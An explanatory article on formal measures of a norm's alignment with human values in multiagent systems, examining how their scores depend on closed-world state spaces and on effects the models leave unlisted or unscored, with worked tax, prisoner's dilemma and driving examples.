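# Closed-world state spaces in formal measures of value alignment

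## How a norm's alignment with a value is defined and computed

In the study of multiagent systems, where many people or programs act on one another in a shared environment, a norm is a rule that a designer or an authority sets, such as a tax or a speed limit. It permits an action, forbids it, or changes what the action leads to. Researchers who want such systems to respect human values, such as equality or safety, need a way to tell whether a norm helps or hurts. One proposed method lists the states the system can be in and the moves between them, applies the norm, and averages how good the results are by the standard of the value. This average is a number from -1 to 1, called the degree of alignment of the norm with the value.

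The alignment score is calculated only from the states and moves listed in the model. Any that are left out don't affect the average, whatever they would do in reality, so the score's usefulness depends on how complete the list is.

### A salary, with and without a tax

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with the example of a payday. A person who has an amount of money x receives their salary and then has x plus the salary. In a country with a 20% income tax, the same event leaves them with x plus 0.8 times the salary. A person with €1,000 and a salary of €2,000 therefore ends up with €3,000 without the tax and €2,600 with it.

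A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, given as values for a fixed list of variables. In this example, the list has one entry, the person's money. A transition is a step from one state to another through an action, here "salary received". A transition system consists of the set of states S, the set of actions A and the list T of possible transitions. A path is a sequence of transitions in which each begins where the last one ended, so a year of monthly paydays is a path of length twelve.

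The norm changes T. The tax removes the transition that ends at €3,000 and adds one that ends at €2,600, which may be a state that the untaxed world never contained. Sierra and colleagues call the result a normative world. A set of norms applied together, such as a tax and a fine for evasion, is a normative system.

To assess whether the tax is good, the model needs a value, and each value depends on particular properties of a state. For equality between men and women, Sierra and colleagues count equal salaries and equal parental leave among the relevant properties, but not the fact that engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. The model can't score equality in the payday world as it stands, because its states include only one person's money.

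### Why norms and not agents

The measure comes from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish research council. Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman and three co-authors presented it at a workshop on responsible AI agents in 2019 and put the paper online in 2021. Sierra then developed it further with Nieves Montes.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, give a practical reason for scoring norms rather than scoring agents or building values into their reasoning. Those alternatives need full access to the agents' inner workings, and whoever runs a platform has often not written the programs that interact on it. The operator does control the norms, and can search for the best one by scoring each candidate. The paper is mainly about this search, in which an optimisation algorithm tries to maximise the degree of alignment.

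The approach is consequentialist in that a norm's score depends on the states it leads to. Montes and Sierra contrast this with earlier work by Serramià and colleagues, who also select norms by the values they support but give the algorithm the degree of support as an input. The Barcelona measure calculates the degree of support, which makes it more informative but also dependent on a model of what the norm would do.

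*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions of "value alignment" were diverse and often shallow. Some papers describe it as coordinating objective functions, and others state a broad goal with little indication of how to reach it. The review places Sierra and colleagues in a smaller group whose definitions centre on the relation between norms and values.

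### Closed and open worlds

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), a paper on question-answering systems published as a book chapter the following year, named two ways to interpret information missing from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever does not follow from the database counts as false. In Reiter's airline example, if the database has no entry in which Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the matter unknown. Reiter's other example has four teachers, two of whom the database lists as teaching a certain student. The closed-world assumption implies that the other two do not teach that student, whereas under the open-world assumption the database does not establish whether they do.

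The closed reading saves a lot of writing because false facts usually far outnumber true ones. However, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", as Reiter puts it. It can also produce contradictions. If a database records only that someone is in Boston or in Vancouver, neither location can be proved, so the rule treats both as false and contradicts the record. This cannot happen with a plain list of positive facts, such as a list of transitions. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) later distinguished a companion assumption, domain closure, under which the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist.

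Both assumptions have a counterpart in a transition system, where a transition absent from T cannot happen and a state absent from S does not exist. For alignment scores, a closed world is a model read this way, and an open world is a setting that can produce states, actions or kinds of thing the model does not list.

### The average over all transitions

The 2019 definition starts from a preference between two states. Prf(s, s′) is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how much an agent prefers s′ to s with respect to one value. It is positive if the agent prefers s′, negative if the agent prefers s, and zero if the agent is indifferent. Since preferences are specific to an agent, the resulting alignment is also specific to that agent. Calculating alignment for a group of people, or for several values at once, requires combining the separate preferences. A plain average gives the same result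 whether the values or the people are combined first. With other methods the order can matter, and Sierra and colleagues leave the choice open.

To score a norm n, one takes the world as n has changed it, lists every path in it, adds up the preferences for every transition on every path, and divides by the total number of transitions:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\;\sum_{d=1}^{\mathrm{length}(p)} \mathrm{Prf}_v\big(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\big)}{\sum_{p}\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

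Here p runs over the paths, and p_I[d] and p_F[d] are the states before and after its d-th transition. The score is therefore the average change per step, for better or worse. The relative alignment of two norms is the score of the first minus the score of the second, and a positive result means the first norm serves the value better.

The measured alignment can depend on how the average is taken. In a world with just two paths, one with a single transition worth -0.6 and one with three transitions worth 0.2 each, the formula pools all four transitions and returns 0. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), which adopts the measure, averages within each path first and then across paths, which gives -0.2. The two methods agree whenever all paths have the same length.

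Barez and Torr also give a driving example in which a car can be in the state Safe, Unsafe or Accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays in Safe, no preference ever changes, and the norm scores 0 for safety. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can pass to Unsafe and then to Accident, and Barez and Torr report an average score of about -0.22. The slow norm correctly scores higher, but its 0 could be mistaken for neutrality towards safety, because a score based on changes gives no credit for preserving a good state. The example is only an illustration, and Barez and Torr state that the formalism has not been empirically validated.

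Sierra and colleagues present the equal weights as a starting point. They suggest that a modeller who knows the transition probabilities should use them, since real transitions are not equally likely. A modeller might also give distant states more weight than near ones, or prefer a steady rise to an uneven one. Weighting every path equally is equivalent to choosing each step uniformly at random only if every state has the same number of exits. If some states have one exit and others have five, the two rules produce different averages.

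Listing every path is rarely feasible. Two players with two actions each produce four possible outcomes per round, so there are 4^10, or just over a million, paths of ten rounds. An infinite state space can have infinitely many paths. The paper's practical version draws x paths at random, each of length l, adds up the preferences along them, and divides by x times l. The result is an estimate that becomes more precise as x increases, as usual in random sampling. The choice of l also matters a good deal.

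### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The paper's only worked example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 6 each, and if both defect, they get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The state of the world is the pair (x, y), where x and y are the total gains of A and B so far.

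The paper's first norm imposes no tax. Another takes a third of every gain. The last is an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9.

For the value of equality the paper offers several rival formulas. The most straightforward (Equation 7 in the paper) measures the inequality of a state as the gap between the players divided by the larger holding, and scores a transition by the inequality before it minus the inequality after it:

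$$\mathrm{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}} - \frac{|x'-y'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}$$

Suppose both players cooperate in the first round, and A cooperates while B defects in the second. The second transition scores as follows.

| Norm | After round 1 | After round 2 | Inequality after round 2 | Score of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | (6, 6) | (6, 15) | 9/15 | -0.60 |
| One-third tax | (4, 4) | (4, 10) | 6/10 | -0.60 |
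| Incremental tax | (3, 3) | (3, 7) | 4/7 | -0.57 |

All three scores are negative because the players were equal before the second round and are unequal after it. The one-third tax doesn't change the score, because it shrinks both players' holdings by the same factor and so leaves the ratio used to measure inequality the same. The incremental tax cuts the gap from 9 to 4 and the shared base from 6 to 3, which leaves the players slightly more equal than they would be with no tax. Its relative alignment against no tax is about 0.03 on this single transition.

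The score depends heavily on which formula represents equality. One alternative counts a move towards equality only if A gains from it. A gains nothing in the second round, so the same untaxed transition scores 0. Another subtracts half of B's proportional growth from half of A's and gives -0.30. The last ignores equality and rewards A's own growth, which also gives 0. The paper includes these formulas because people who say they value equality may mean any of them, though the last is far from the word's usual meaning.

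Sierra and colleagues then simulated the game, sampling 20,000 paths of ten rounds each. They did not model strategy. In most runs, one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. The taxes in this experiment therefore affect what the players receive but not what they choose to do, although the paper describes influencing behaviour as the main function of norms.

Under the first formula, the incremental tax ranked first in every run with one fixed player, and the other two norms tied for second. The two intermediate formulas produced three-way ties except in the run where B always defected and so could never end up behind A. In that run, the incremental tax ranked first again. Under the formula for A's own gain, when A always cooperated, having no tax ranked first, followed by the one-third tax and then the incremental tax. The paper reports a three-way tie under every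 formula when both players chose at random.

These rankings rest on very small differences because the intermediate states cancel out of the first formula. The formula subtracts each later inequality from the one before it, so every intermediate state on a path appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. This leaves the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end, divided by the number of rounds. For the two-round path without tax, this gives (0 - 0.60)/2, or -0.30, if one counts the players as equal before they have earned anything. (Some such convention is necessary because the formula divides zero by zero at (0, 0).) Over ten rounds from an equal start, no path can score below -0.1, and most of the nominal range from -1 to 1 is unused.

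The tie under random play is questionable for the same reason. The paper attributes it to two random players making an egalitarian society, in which none of the norms adds inequality. The two do earn the same on average, but the formula depends on the gap between them at the end of each individual path, and chance can leave one player ahead. For example, after one round of mutual defection and one in which only B defects, the players finish at (3, 12) without tax, an inequality of 0.75, and at (3, 7) under the incremental tax, an inequality of 0.57. From an equal start at zero, no sequence of moves leaves the players less equal under the incremental tax than under no tax, and many leave them more equal, so the exact average must favour the incremental tax.

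Its advantage, calculated over ten rounds, is only about 0.004 per round, but this is larger than the advantage of roughly 0.003 behind the win the paper reports when one player always cooperates. (When one player always defects, the advantage is about 0.017.) The paper gives the order of the norms but not their scores, so a reader cannot tell why one difference counts as a win and the other as a tie. The experiment is most safely used as a demonstration of the method, because it provides little evidence about taxes, or even about these three taxes in this game.

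### Scoring only the final state

Montes and Sierra changed the definition in their 2022 paper by replacing preferences between pairs of states with a value function, a formula f that the designer chooses to score each state from -1 to 1 for one value. They draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, for whom values are abstract and become concrete goals only in a context. Equality may mean redistributing wealth in tax policy but splitting chores evenly in a household. The designer commits to one such meaning by choosing the value function. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises the idea to an alignment function that gives a number to any entity in a domain, whether or not it is a state.

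The alignment of a normative system N is then the expected score of the state in which a path ends:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_v(\mathrm{out}(P_N))\big]$$

P_N is a random path that the norms allow, and out(P_N) is its last state. In practice, one simulates many paths of the same length, scores the last state of each and averages the scores.

For equality, the value function is 1 - 2 × the Gini index, the standard measure of inequality in income or wealth. The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, so the value function is 1 for perfect equality and approaches -1 for extreme inequality.

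The first difference is that the score now measures a level rather than a change. The slow car that scored 0 for staying safe would get whatever score the designer gives to Safe, presumably a high one. The drawback is that a norm's score includes credit for conditions the norm did nothing to bring about. In the simulated tax society of the 2022 paper, the starting distribution of wealth already scores 0.34 for equality before any norm has had an effect, and the best norms that the search found reach 0.95, so their own contribution is 0.61. Relative alignment corrects for this if one compares the norms with a baseline under which nothing happens. Montes and Sierra use such a baseline when they divide the credit among the individual norms of a system.

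The other change is that states before the final one no longer count. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) gives an intermediate version of the measure, which keeps the average over transitions from the 2019 paper but uses a preference that depends only on the new state, 1 - 4 × the Gini index. With two players the index cannot exceed one half, so the factor of 4 makes the preference range from -1 to 1. Two histories of the untaxed game show the difference. In the first, both players cooperate twice and reach (12, 12) by way of (6, 6). In the second, B exploits A and then A exploits B, so they reach (9, 9) by way of (0, 9). The 2021 version gives the first history an average of 1 and the second an average of 0, because the state (0, 9) scores -1. If only the final state counts, both histories score 1.

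The two histories also tie under the first formula of the 2019 paper, both scoring 0, because the intermediate states cancel there too. So the shift from "all transitions" to "the end state" has a smaller effect when preferences are differences between state scores than when they score each new state on its own, where the effect is large.

When only the end state is scored, the choice of path length can change the result. The turbulent history scores -1 if it stops after one round and 1 if it stops after two. Montes and Sierra fix the length for computational convenience and note that one could instead apply the value function to every visited state and take the average or the minimum. The minimum would suit a value like safety, where a single accident along the way matters more than a good final state.

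Neither version accounts for anything the designer left out of the value function. In the 2021 study, a pair of players who always cooperate and a pair who always defect both reach the highest possible alignment with equality, because the two players in each pair always gain the same amount. The cooperators end up with twice as much money, but the measure captures that difference only if the designer scores a second value. The state already includes the amounts, so this requires just a new formula over the same variables.

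## Where the measure assumes that every state is known, and when that is true

Sierra and colleagues define an alignment score for a particular world (S, A, T), so a score computed from an incomplete list of states is still correct for the world as listed. Someone who uses the score to choose a norm for a real country, road or website assumes that every state is known.

### What the modeller has to list

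Sierra and colleagues adopt four postulates from an earlier manifesto on the design of online social systems. Such a system consists of a social world and the agents in it. The social world has "a fixed ontology", so the kinds of things and properties in it never change. At any moment there is one explicit state, "unique and the same for all agents". That state changes only through "admissible events" and actions that comply with the system's regulations.

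The modeller first chooses the variables that make up a state. Two situations that agree on every variable are the same state, whatever else differs. If the payday model includes money but not debt, a person with €2,600 and no debts is in the same state as a person with €2,600 and a €50,000 loan. Any value function then gives both the same value, because its only input is the state.

The modeller must also list the actions, and a norm can regulate only actions on the list. In Sierra and colleagues' definition, applying a norm may add states and transitions but does not change the set of actions. People often respond to a new rule by doing something they had no reason to do before. Under an income tax, for example, an employee might ask to receive part of the salary as a company car. The model of the taxed world includes that action only if the modeller thought of it in advance.

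To define the transitions, the modeller needs to know which state each action leads to, with and without the norm. This is easy for the salary tax because the norm fixes the new amount. For a speed limit, the modeller has to find out empirically how slower driving affects the number of accidents before calculating the score.

Assuming that all transitions are equally likely makes missing outcomes harder to notice. If a modeller instead estimates from data how often each outcome follows an action, probabilities that add up to less than one show that an outcome is missing. With equal weights, the modeller divides by the number of listed outcomes, so the total is always one, however many are missing.

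Each value needs its own list of relevant properties. The preference between two states depends only on how far each state satisfies those properties, so the chosen variables must be able to express them. Sierra and colleagues leave the general method for measuring satisfaction, and for turning it into a preference, to future work. They also leave open how to combine values and how the equal weights affect the results. They do not include the completeness of the state list among their open problems.

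Finally, the modeller sets the path length, and anything that happens after the last step has no effect on the score. In ten rounds of the untaxed prisoner's dilemma, nobody can earn more than 90, so states in which a player has 99 never affect the score, even though the model includes them. A norm whose harm builds up slowly can therefore look harmless even in a model that contains the harmful states.

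### The missing tax revenue

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of leaving out a variable. Its state (x, y) records only what players A and B have gained. Two of the three norms tax those gains, but the money leaves the players' holdings and goes to nobody, because the model has no treasury to receive it.

In the earlier history where both players cooperate once and B then exploits A, the players hold 21 between them without tax. The one-third tax removes 7 of this and the incremental tax removes 11, more than half. How an authority used that money would greatly affect equality, as the table shows for three possible uses. Inequality is again the gap between the players' holdings divided by the larger holding.

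| Norm | Holdings (A, B) | Revenue | Inequality if the revenue vanishes | If the players share it equally | If A receives all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | (6, 15) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One-third tax | (4, 10) | 7 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Incremental tax | (3, 7) | 11 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The published model is the column where the revenue vanishes. In that column, the one-third tax does not improve equality, and the incremental tax ranks first by a small margin. If the authority returns the money in equal shares, both taxes improve equality considerably. If it gives all the money to A, the poorer player, the one-third tax ranks first, because the incremental tax raises so much that A ends up with twice as much as B.

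The effect is also large compared with the gap between the norms when the revenue is lost. Repeating this two-round history five times gives a ten-round path with the same proportions. On this path, the one-third tax scores -0.060 per round if the revenue is lost and -0.044 if it is shared equally. The difference of about 0.016 is more than five times the incremental tax's advantage of about 0.003 over no tax on the same path.

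Adding the treasury would require at least a third variable. Each pair (x, y) would then split into many states, one for every amount the treasury might hold, and the modeller would need new transitions for spending the money. Leaving out one variable therefore leaves out many states. The payday example has the same gap. Its state records only one person's money, so €400 of the €2,000 salary disappears.

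### The missing tenth in the car example

Barez and Torr present their version of the measure as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Such a model normally assigns a probability to each possible next state. Their definition instead uses a set of transitions and a function that returns one next state for each state and action.

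Barez and Torr's car example nevertheless assigns probabilities to some transitions. Driving slowly from Safe leads to Safe with probability 0.9, driving fast from Safe leads to Unsafe with probability 0.8, and driving fast from Unsafe leads to Accident with probability 0.6. Barez and Torr do not explain what happens the rest of the time. With three states and two actions there are 18 conceivable transitions, and they list only these three.

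The norm "always drive slow" scores exactly 0 for safety because its only listed transition goes from Safe to Safe. The 0.9 plays no part in the calculation. On Barez and Torr's figures, preference falls by 0.2 from Safe to Unsafe and by another 0.4 from Unsafe to Accident. If one adds these up (they caution that preferences may not be additive), going straight from Safe to Accident costs 0.6. Suppose the missing tenth consists of accidents. One step of slow driving from Safe then scores

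$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-0.6) = -0.06$$

If the missing tenth of the probability leads to Unsafe instead, the step scores -0.02. Slow driving still scores higher than fast driving over one step, since fast driving scores -0.16 even if the car stays safe the remaining fifth of the time. But the risk accumulates over repeated steps. At 0.9 per step, the chance that a slow car follows the listed transition at all ten of ten steps is only about 35%.

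The gaps can also lower a norm's score. The list has no transition for slowing down in an unsafe state, so a car that has become unsafe can never return to safety, which makes fast driving look worse than it may be. The average also depends on which paths are included. Barez and Torr report an average of about -0.22 over four paths under the fast norm but don't name the paths. One set that gives -0.225 consists of Safe to Unsafe (-0.2), Unsafe to Accident (-0.4), both steps together (an average of -0.3) and a path that stays in Safe (0). Without the last path, the average would be -0.3.

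Barez and Torr acknowledge that deterministic transitions may oversimplify and that real environments may not have the Markov property, and they doubt that anyone could list every path in a large model. They add that the formalism has no way to monitor alignment as norms, values and environments change. They suggest using probabilistic transitions or a partially observable model, in which the agent is unsure which state it is in. Probabilistic transitions would have exposed the missing tenth. However, both remedies only spread probability over states the modeller has already listed, so neither adds a state that nobody thought of.

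### Why sampling does not help, and why infinity is not the problem

Sampling avoids listing every path, since that list is usually too long to write out. It still needs a full list of states and transitions, because the computer builds each random path by picking one listed transition after another. A state missing from the list cannot appear in any sample, however large.

The standard error, the usual measure of sampling error, can therefore give false confidence. If each path's score lies between -1 and 1, the standard deviation across paths is at most 1, so the standard error of the average is at most 1 divided by the square root of the number of paths. This limit is about 0.045 for 500 paths and about 0.007 for the 20,000 paths that Sierra and colleagues sampled. Under their simplest equality formula, a ten-round path from an equal start scores between -0.1 and 0, so the standard error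 for 20,000 paths is at most about 0.0004.

These figures measure how far the estimate is likely to be from the model's exact score, but not how accurately the model represents the world. In the ten-round path above, returning the one-third tax to the players changed the score by 0.016, about 40 times the largest possible standard error. Repeating the experiment with new random numbers would not reveal this difference, since every run would draw from the same list and lose the same revenue.

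A model with infinitely many states can still have the same difficulty, because a short rule can define an infinite set completely. Sierra and colleagues mention infinite state spaces as a reason to limit the length of paths, and the prisoner's dilemma has one if the players can go on forever. From any state (x, y) of the untaxed game there are exactly four next states: (x + 6, y + 6), (x + 9, y), (x, y + 9) and (x + 3, y + 3). This rule generates infinitely many states, but both totals are always multiples of 3, and no state contains a third player or a treasury.

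### Platforms that decide what can happen

There is a good case for the closed-world assumption in one class of systems. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Plaza and Noriega, who also co-authored the original alignment paper, describe online systems in which people and software agents interact only through the system's interface. Every action is a message to the system. The software controls who may enter and what each participant can do, and information about outside events also arrives through the interface. They call this a "closed-world environment" and give Uber, Airbnb and the management of outpatient services in a large hospital as examples.

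In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza separate the inside of a system from its outside, and hold that only attempted actions that comply with the system's constraints can affect it. They add an optional assumption that closely matches the alignment measure: a finite set of variables defines the state, anyone assessing the system can observe their values while it runs, and the values change only when an attempted action takes effect or the system recognises a relevant outside event.

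The assumption can be true of an online auction because the program creates the transitions, so the designer does not have to discover them. Suppose the state consists of the highest bid, the name of the bidder and the time left. If the highest bid is €60 and someone offers €50, the software rejects the offer and the state stays the same. If the designer adds a norm that each bid must exceed the last by at least €5, they know exactly how it changes the list of transitions. Chess and many computer games are closed in the same way.

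Such a system can have a closed state space even though anyone may join. Sierra and colleagues call their multiagent system "open", meaning that agents come and go and make their own decisions. This freedom doesn't add possible states, but it makes their probabilities uncertain because, as Noriega and Plaza point out in the chapter on the four settings, the system has no access to how its participants decide. An auction house, for example, can know every possible outcome and still have to estimate how often each one occurs.

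The defence is convincing as long as the value concerns something the platform controls. An auction's rules and records determine whether it treats equal bids equally, but whether the goods go to the people who need them most depends on the bidders' lives, which the auction does not record. A platform can therefore be called closed only relative to a particular value.

For many commercial platforms, the important effects lie outside the platform's records. A ride-hailing company's database may record a completed ride as a route, a fare and a rating, but the ride also puts a car on a street with cyclists and other traffic. A booking on a lodging site affects neighbours who never use the site. In one of the chapter's examples, a software travel assistant books a tourist apartment that a lodging marketplace lists but that does not exist. The booking can be valid in every respect within the marketplace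 even though the traveller has nowhere to sleep.

One step of Noriega and Plaza's design method is to identify the part of the physical world that the system needs to capture, such as accidents and fuel consumption in a traffic system. This can make a platform's state far more informative. But the guarantee of completeness doesn't cover the added variables, because the designer can choose how the system records an accident but not what can happen on the road. The chapter is a position paper and doesn't measure how platforms affect people outside them.

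Simulations of public policy raise the same issue. *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design* (Noriega and Plaza, 2022) discusses a model of household water use in a medium-sized city. Its physical part represents the "fragment of the real world" that the designers consider relevant, including the total water supply, the cost of treating a ton of water, the litres used in a shower and the savings from an ecological toilet. For each policy instrument, such as a subsidy or a progressive tariff, the designers also specify which indicators of the simulated world it affects.

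The simulated city is closed by construction, as an auction is, but the real city is open. If a higher tariff led some households to drill private wells, the simulation could show this only if its designers had included wells. Noriega and Plaza recommend calibrating the model and testing it under different starting conditions. These checks can uncover wrong numbers, and a mismatch between the simulated results and the real city may reveal that something is missing from the model. But they cannot show in advance how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried.

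The chapter on the four settings distinguishes closed systems from agents acting "in the wild", whose actions affect the real world directly. For those agents, Noriega and Plaza rely on risk management instead of a complete list of states. They propose limits on what agents can do, insurance, research that gives early warning of new hazards, and procedures for assigning responsibility after harm. They also suggest building closed online environments around such agents where possible. Their defence of the closed world therefore applies to systems designed to be closed, and does not support scoring a norm for an open city in the same way.

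### Scoring norms without states

One could try to avoid listing states by scoring norms from judgements of actions, as *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) does. For each value, it gives an action two numbers between -1 and 1, α⁺ for how praiseworthy the action is to perform and α⁻ for how praiseworthy it is to skip. Negative numbers mean blame. Performing and skipping the same action cannot both be praiseworthy, or both be blameworthy.

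A norm obliges, permits or prohibits an action in a given context. Its support for the value, which Serramia and colleagues call promotion, follows directly from the two judgements:

$$\text{promotion} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha^+ - \alpha^-}{2} & \text{if the norm obliges the action} \\[2ex] \lambda \cdot \dfrac{\alpha^+ - \alpha^-}{2} & \text{if it permits the action} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{\alpha^+ - \alpha^-}{2} & \text{if it prohibits the action} \end{cases}$$

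The decision-maker chooses λ between 0 and 1 to set how much a permission counts relative to an obligation.

Serramia and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which agents walk from one point to another and come across garbage, which they can kick aside or carry to a bin. Cleaning up garbage in one's way is rated 0.8 for civility and not doing so is rated 0, so an obligation to clean up promotes civility by 0.4. The corresponding ratings for timeliness are -0.5 and 0.5, so the same obligation scores -0.5 for timeliness. Civility ranks above timeliness and has twice the weight. With λ set to 1, the three candidate norms compare as follows.

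| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up garbage in their way | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all garbage they see | 0.5 | -1.0 | 0 |
| Agents may kick garbage out of their way | -1.0 | 1.0 | -1.0 |

The method selects the first norm without using transitions or paths, but the designer must still supply a finite set of actions, the contexts in which each is possible, the candidate norms, the values and their ranking, and two judgements for each combination of action and value. Even this small game, with three actions in context and two values, requires twelve numbers for these judgements. The designer must also record which norms are incompatible and which make others redundant, so that the method can search for the best consistent set.

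These lists can also have gaps. The game includes kicking and cleaning up garbage but not dropping it, so the most obvious norm, a ban on littering, cannot be a candidate. In an earlier version of the approach, *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) similarly assume that an authority already has a collection of norms and knows how they relate to one another. They note that Madrid's public participation website was hosting more than two thousand local proposals at the time. Even a list that long is easier for people to read and add to than the states of a simulated society.

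The consequences of actions still influence the scores in this method. Serramia and colleagues give kicking garbage the lowest score for civility because it could spread rubbish, block another agent's path or even hurt someone. A transition system would represent these outcomes as separate states, but here they are reasons for a single number. This lets a person allow for vague or unusual consequences that nobody could model precisely, but readers cannot tell from the score which consequences the person considered, and no simulation can check it.

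Serramia and colleagues applied their method to the 2017 European Values Study, scoring laws on divorce and on adoption by same-sex couples in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. For adoption, they converted answers on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as others into judgements from -1 to 1. Permission to adopt scored 0.56 in Sweden, 0.07 in the Czech Republic and -0.62 in Albania. These scores depend only on respondents' opinions, so they do not predict how the law would affect children or parents.

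The survey had no questions about skipping these actions, so Serramia and colleagues assumed that skipping an action deserves the opposite judgement to performing it. The assumption is harmless here because treating skipping as neutral would halve every score and leave the recommended laws unchanged.

Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian and that it may not be possible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They also assume that the designer already knows the society's values and the candidate norms. They consider the method useful where system designers have full control, but possibly less useful in "less controlled environments" where norms or values emerge on their own. In those environments, the method could still score a norm after it emerged, but the designer could not have included that norm among the candidates beforehand.

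## Side effects that the model omits or does not score

A side effect is an unintended change that a norm or an action causes and that the score does not count. Some side effects are unscored, meaning that the state records them but no value function uses them, as when an equality score leaves out a fall in everyone's wealth. Other side effects are unmodelled, because the state has no variable for them. For example, a tax may drive people abroad, but a model without borders cannot represent this.

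An unscored effect is much easier to fix than an unmodelled one, because the designer only has to write another formula and apply it to the existing simulated paths. An unmodelled effect, such as the spending of the tax revenue in the prisoner's dilemma, requires new variables and a new simulation.

### A tax society with ten evaders

The simulated tax society in Montes and Sierra's 2022 paper has clear examples of unscored effects. Each of its 200 agents starts with a random amount of money between 0 and 100. At every step, an authority taxes each agent's wealth, puts the money in a common fund that grows by 5%, and pays the whole fund back to the agents. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to skip the tax and must pay it plus a fine if the authority catches them. The model's state records each agent's wealth and which fifth of the wealth ranking the agent is in.

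Four norms govern the society: the tax rate for each fifth, the share of the fund that each fifth gets back, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine. A genetic algorithm searches for the best combination of the twelve adjustable numbers in these norms. It starts with 100 random candidates. It scores each one by simulating 500 ten-step paths, combines high-scoring candidates into new ones, and repeats these steps until a candidate scores high enough or the search stops improving.

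Montes and Sierra ran the search for equality, using the Gini formula, and for fairness, by which they mean that evaders should end up poor:

$$f_{\text{fair}} = 2 \times (\text{share of evaders in the poorest fifth}) - 1$$

They also searched for norms that serve both values, once by multiplying the two scores and once by maximising the lower of the two. The percentages in the last column of the table follow from the fairness scores.

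| Norms chosen to maximise | Equality | Fairness | Evaders in the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms (starting state) | 0.34 | -0.59 | 20.5% |
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | 36% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 96.5% |
| The product of both | 0.71 | 0.88 | 94% |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 87% |

The equality norms take between 20% and 35% of the wealth of each fifth at every step and return the fund fairly evenly, so the agents' holdings converge. In the sample path that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders end up as the richest agents. The fairness score of -0.28 is a sign of this problem but a poor measure of it. Before any norm applies, chance puts about a fifth of the evaders in the poorest fifth, so the equality norms raise the fairness score by 0.31. The formula counts only the evaders in the poorest fifth, so the score rises when evaders become poor but does not fall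 when they move from the middle to the top.

The fairness norms harm a different group, law-abiding agents who become poor. At every step, the norms tax the second-richest fifth at 72% and the richest, where uncaught evaders tend to be, at 66%, and they give 42% of the fund to the middle fifth. The poorest fifth pays 1% and gets back only 2% of the fund, so anyone who falls into it, evader or not, has little chance of getting out. This fifth always has 40 members, and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are law-abiding. Montes and Sierra report that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

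Neither score reflects this harm. The fairness formula depends only on evaders, and equality rises from 0.34 to 0.60 because the overall wealth distribution narrows. A designer who saw only these two scores would conclude that the fairness norms improve the society in both respects.

### Noticing a harm that nobody has scored

Montes and Sierra noticed the harm by plotting the wealth of all 200 agents. This works well when the state has so few variables. A larger model has far more possible plots than anyone can look at, so someone has to guess which ones to draw.

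One of their analytical tools, value compatibility, is the lowest score that a set of norms gets on any of the chosen values, so it can reveal conflicts only between values for which the designer has already written formulas. The Shapley value is more useful here. It divides the improvement over the starting state among the norms by averaging how much each one adds across every possible order of introducing them. For the fairness norms, catching evaders gets 0.46, redistribution 0.45, the fine 0.42 and tax collection 0.19. Redistribution affects all 200 agents, so its large share suggests that the norms achieve fairness partly by moving law-abiding agents' money. This gives the designer a reason to look for collateral harm before anyone has written a formula for it, though it doesn't show who suffers or how badly.

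Another possibility is to rely on people's ordinary sense of what is wrong. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions, which define what an AI system should maximise, with employment contracts, which never cover every case. Workers fill the gaps with the norms of their community. Someone whose contract mentions only speed still knows not to knock over a colleague. The paper argues that AI systems will need technical tools for doing the same. A simple equivalent for an alignment score would be to show the simulated outcomes to the people the norm would affect. They could object to a harm that the designer never thought to score, as long as the simulation includes it.

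### Work, prices and emigration

The tax society omits much of a real economy. Its agents don't work, so a 72% levy on their wealth cannot discourage them from earning. It has no prices, so paying 42% of the fund to the middle fifth cannot raise their rents. The population stays at 200 because nobody can leave. Inspections are free, so the search can set the probability of catching an evader at 45% without taking anything from the fund. The agents also make no decisions, so evaders always evade and the rest always pay, whatever the rates.

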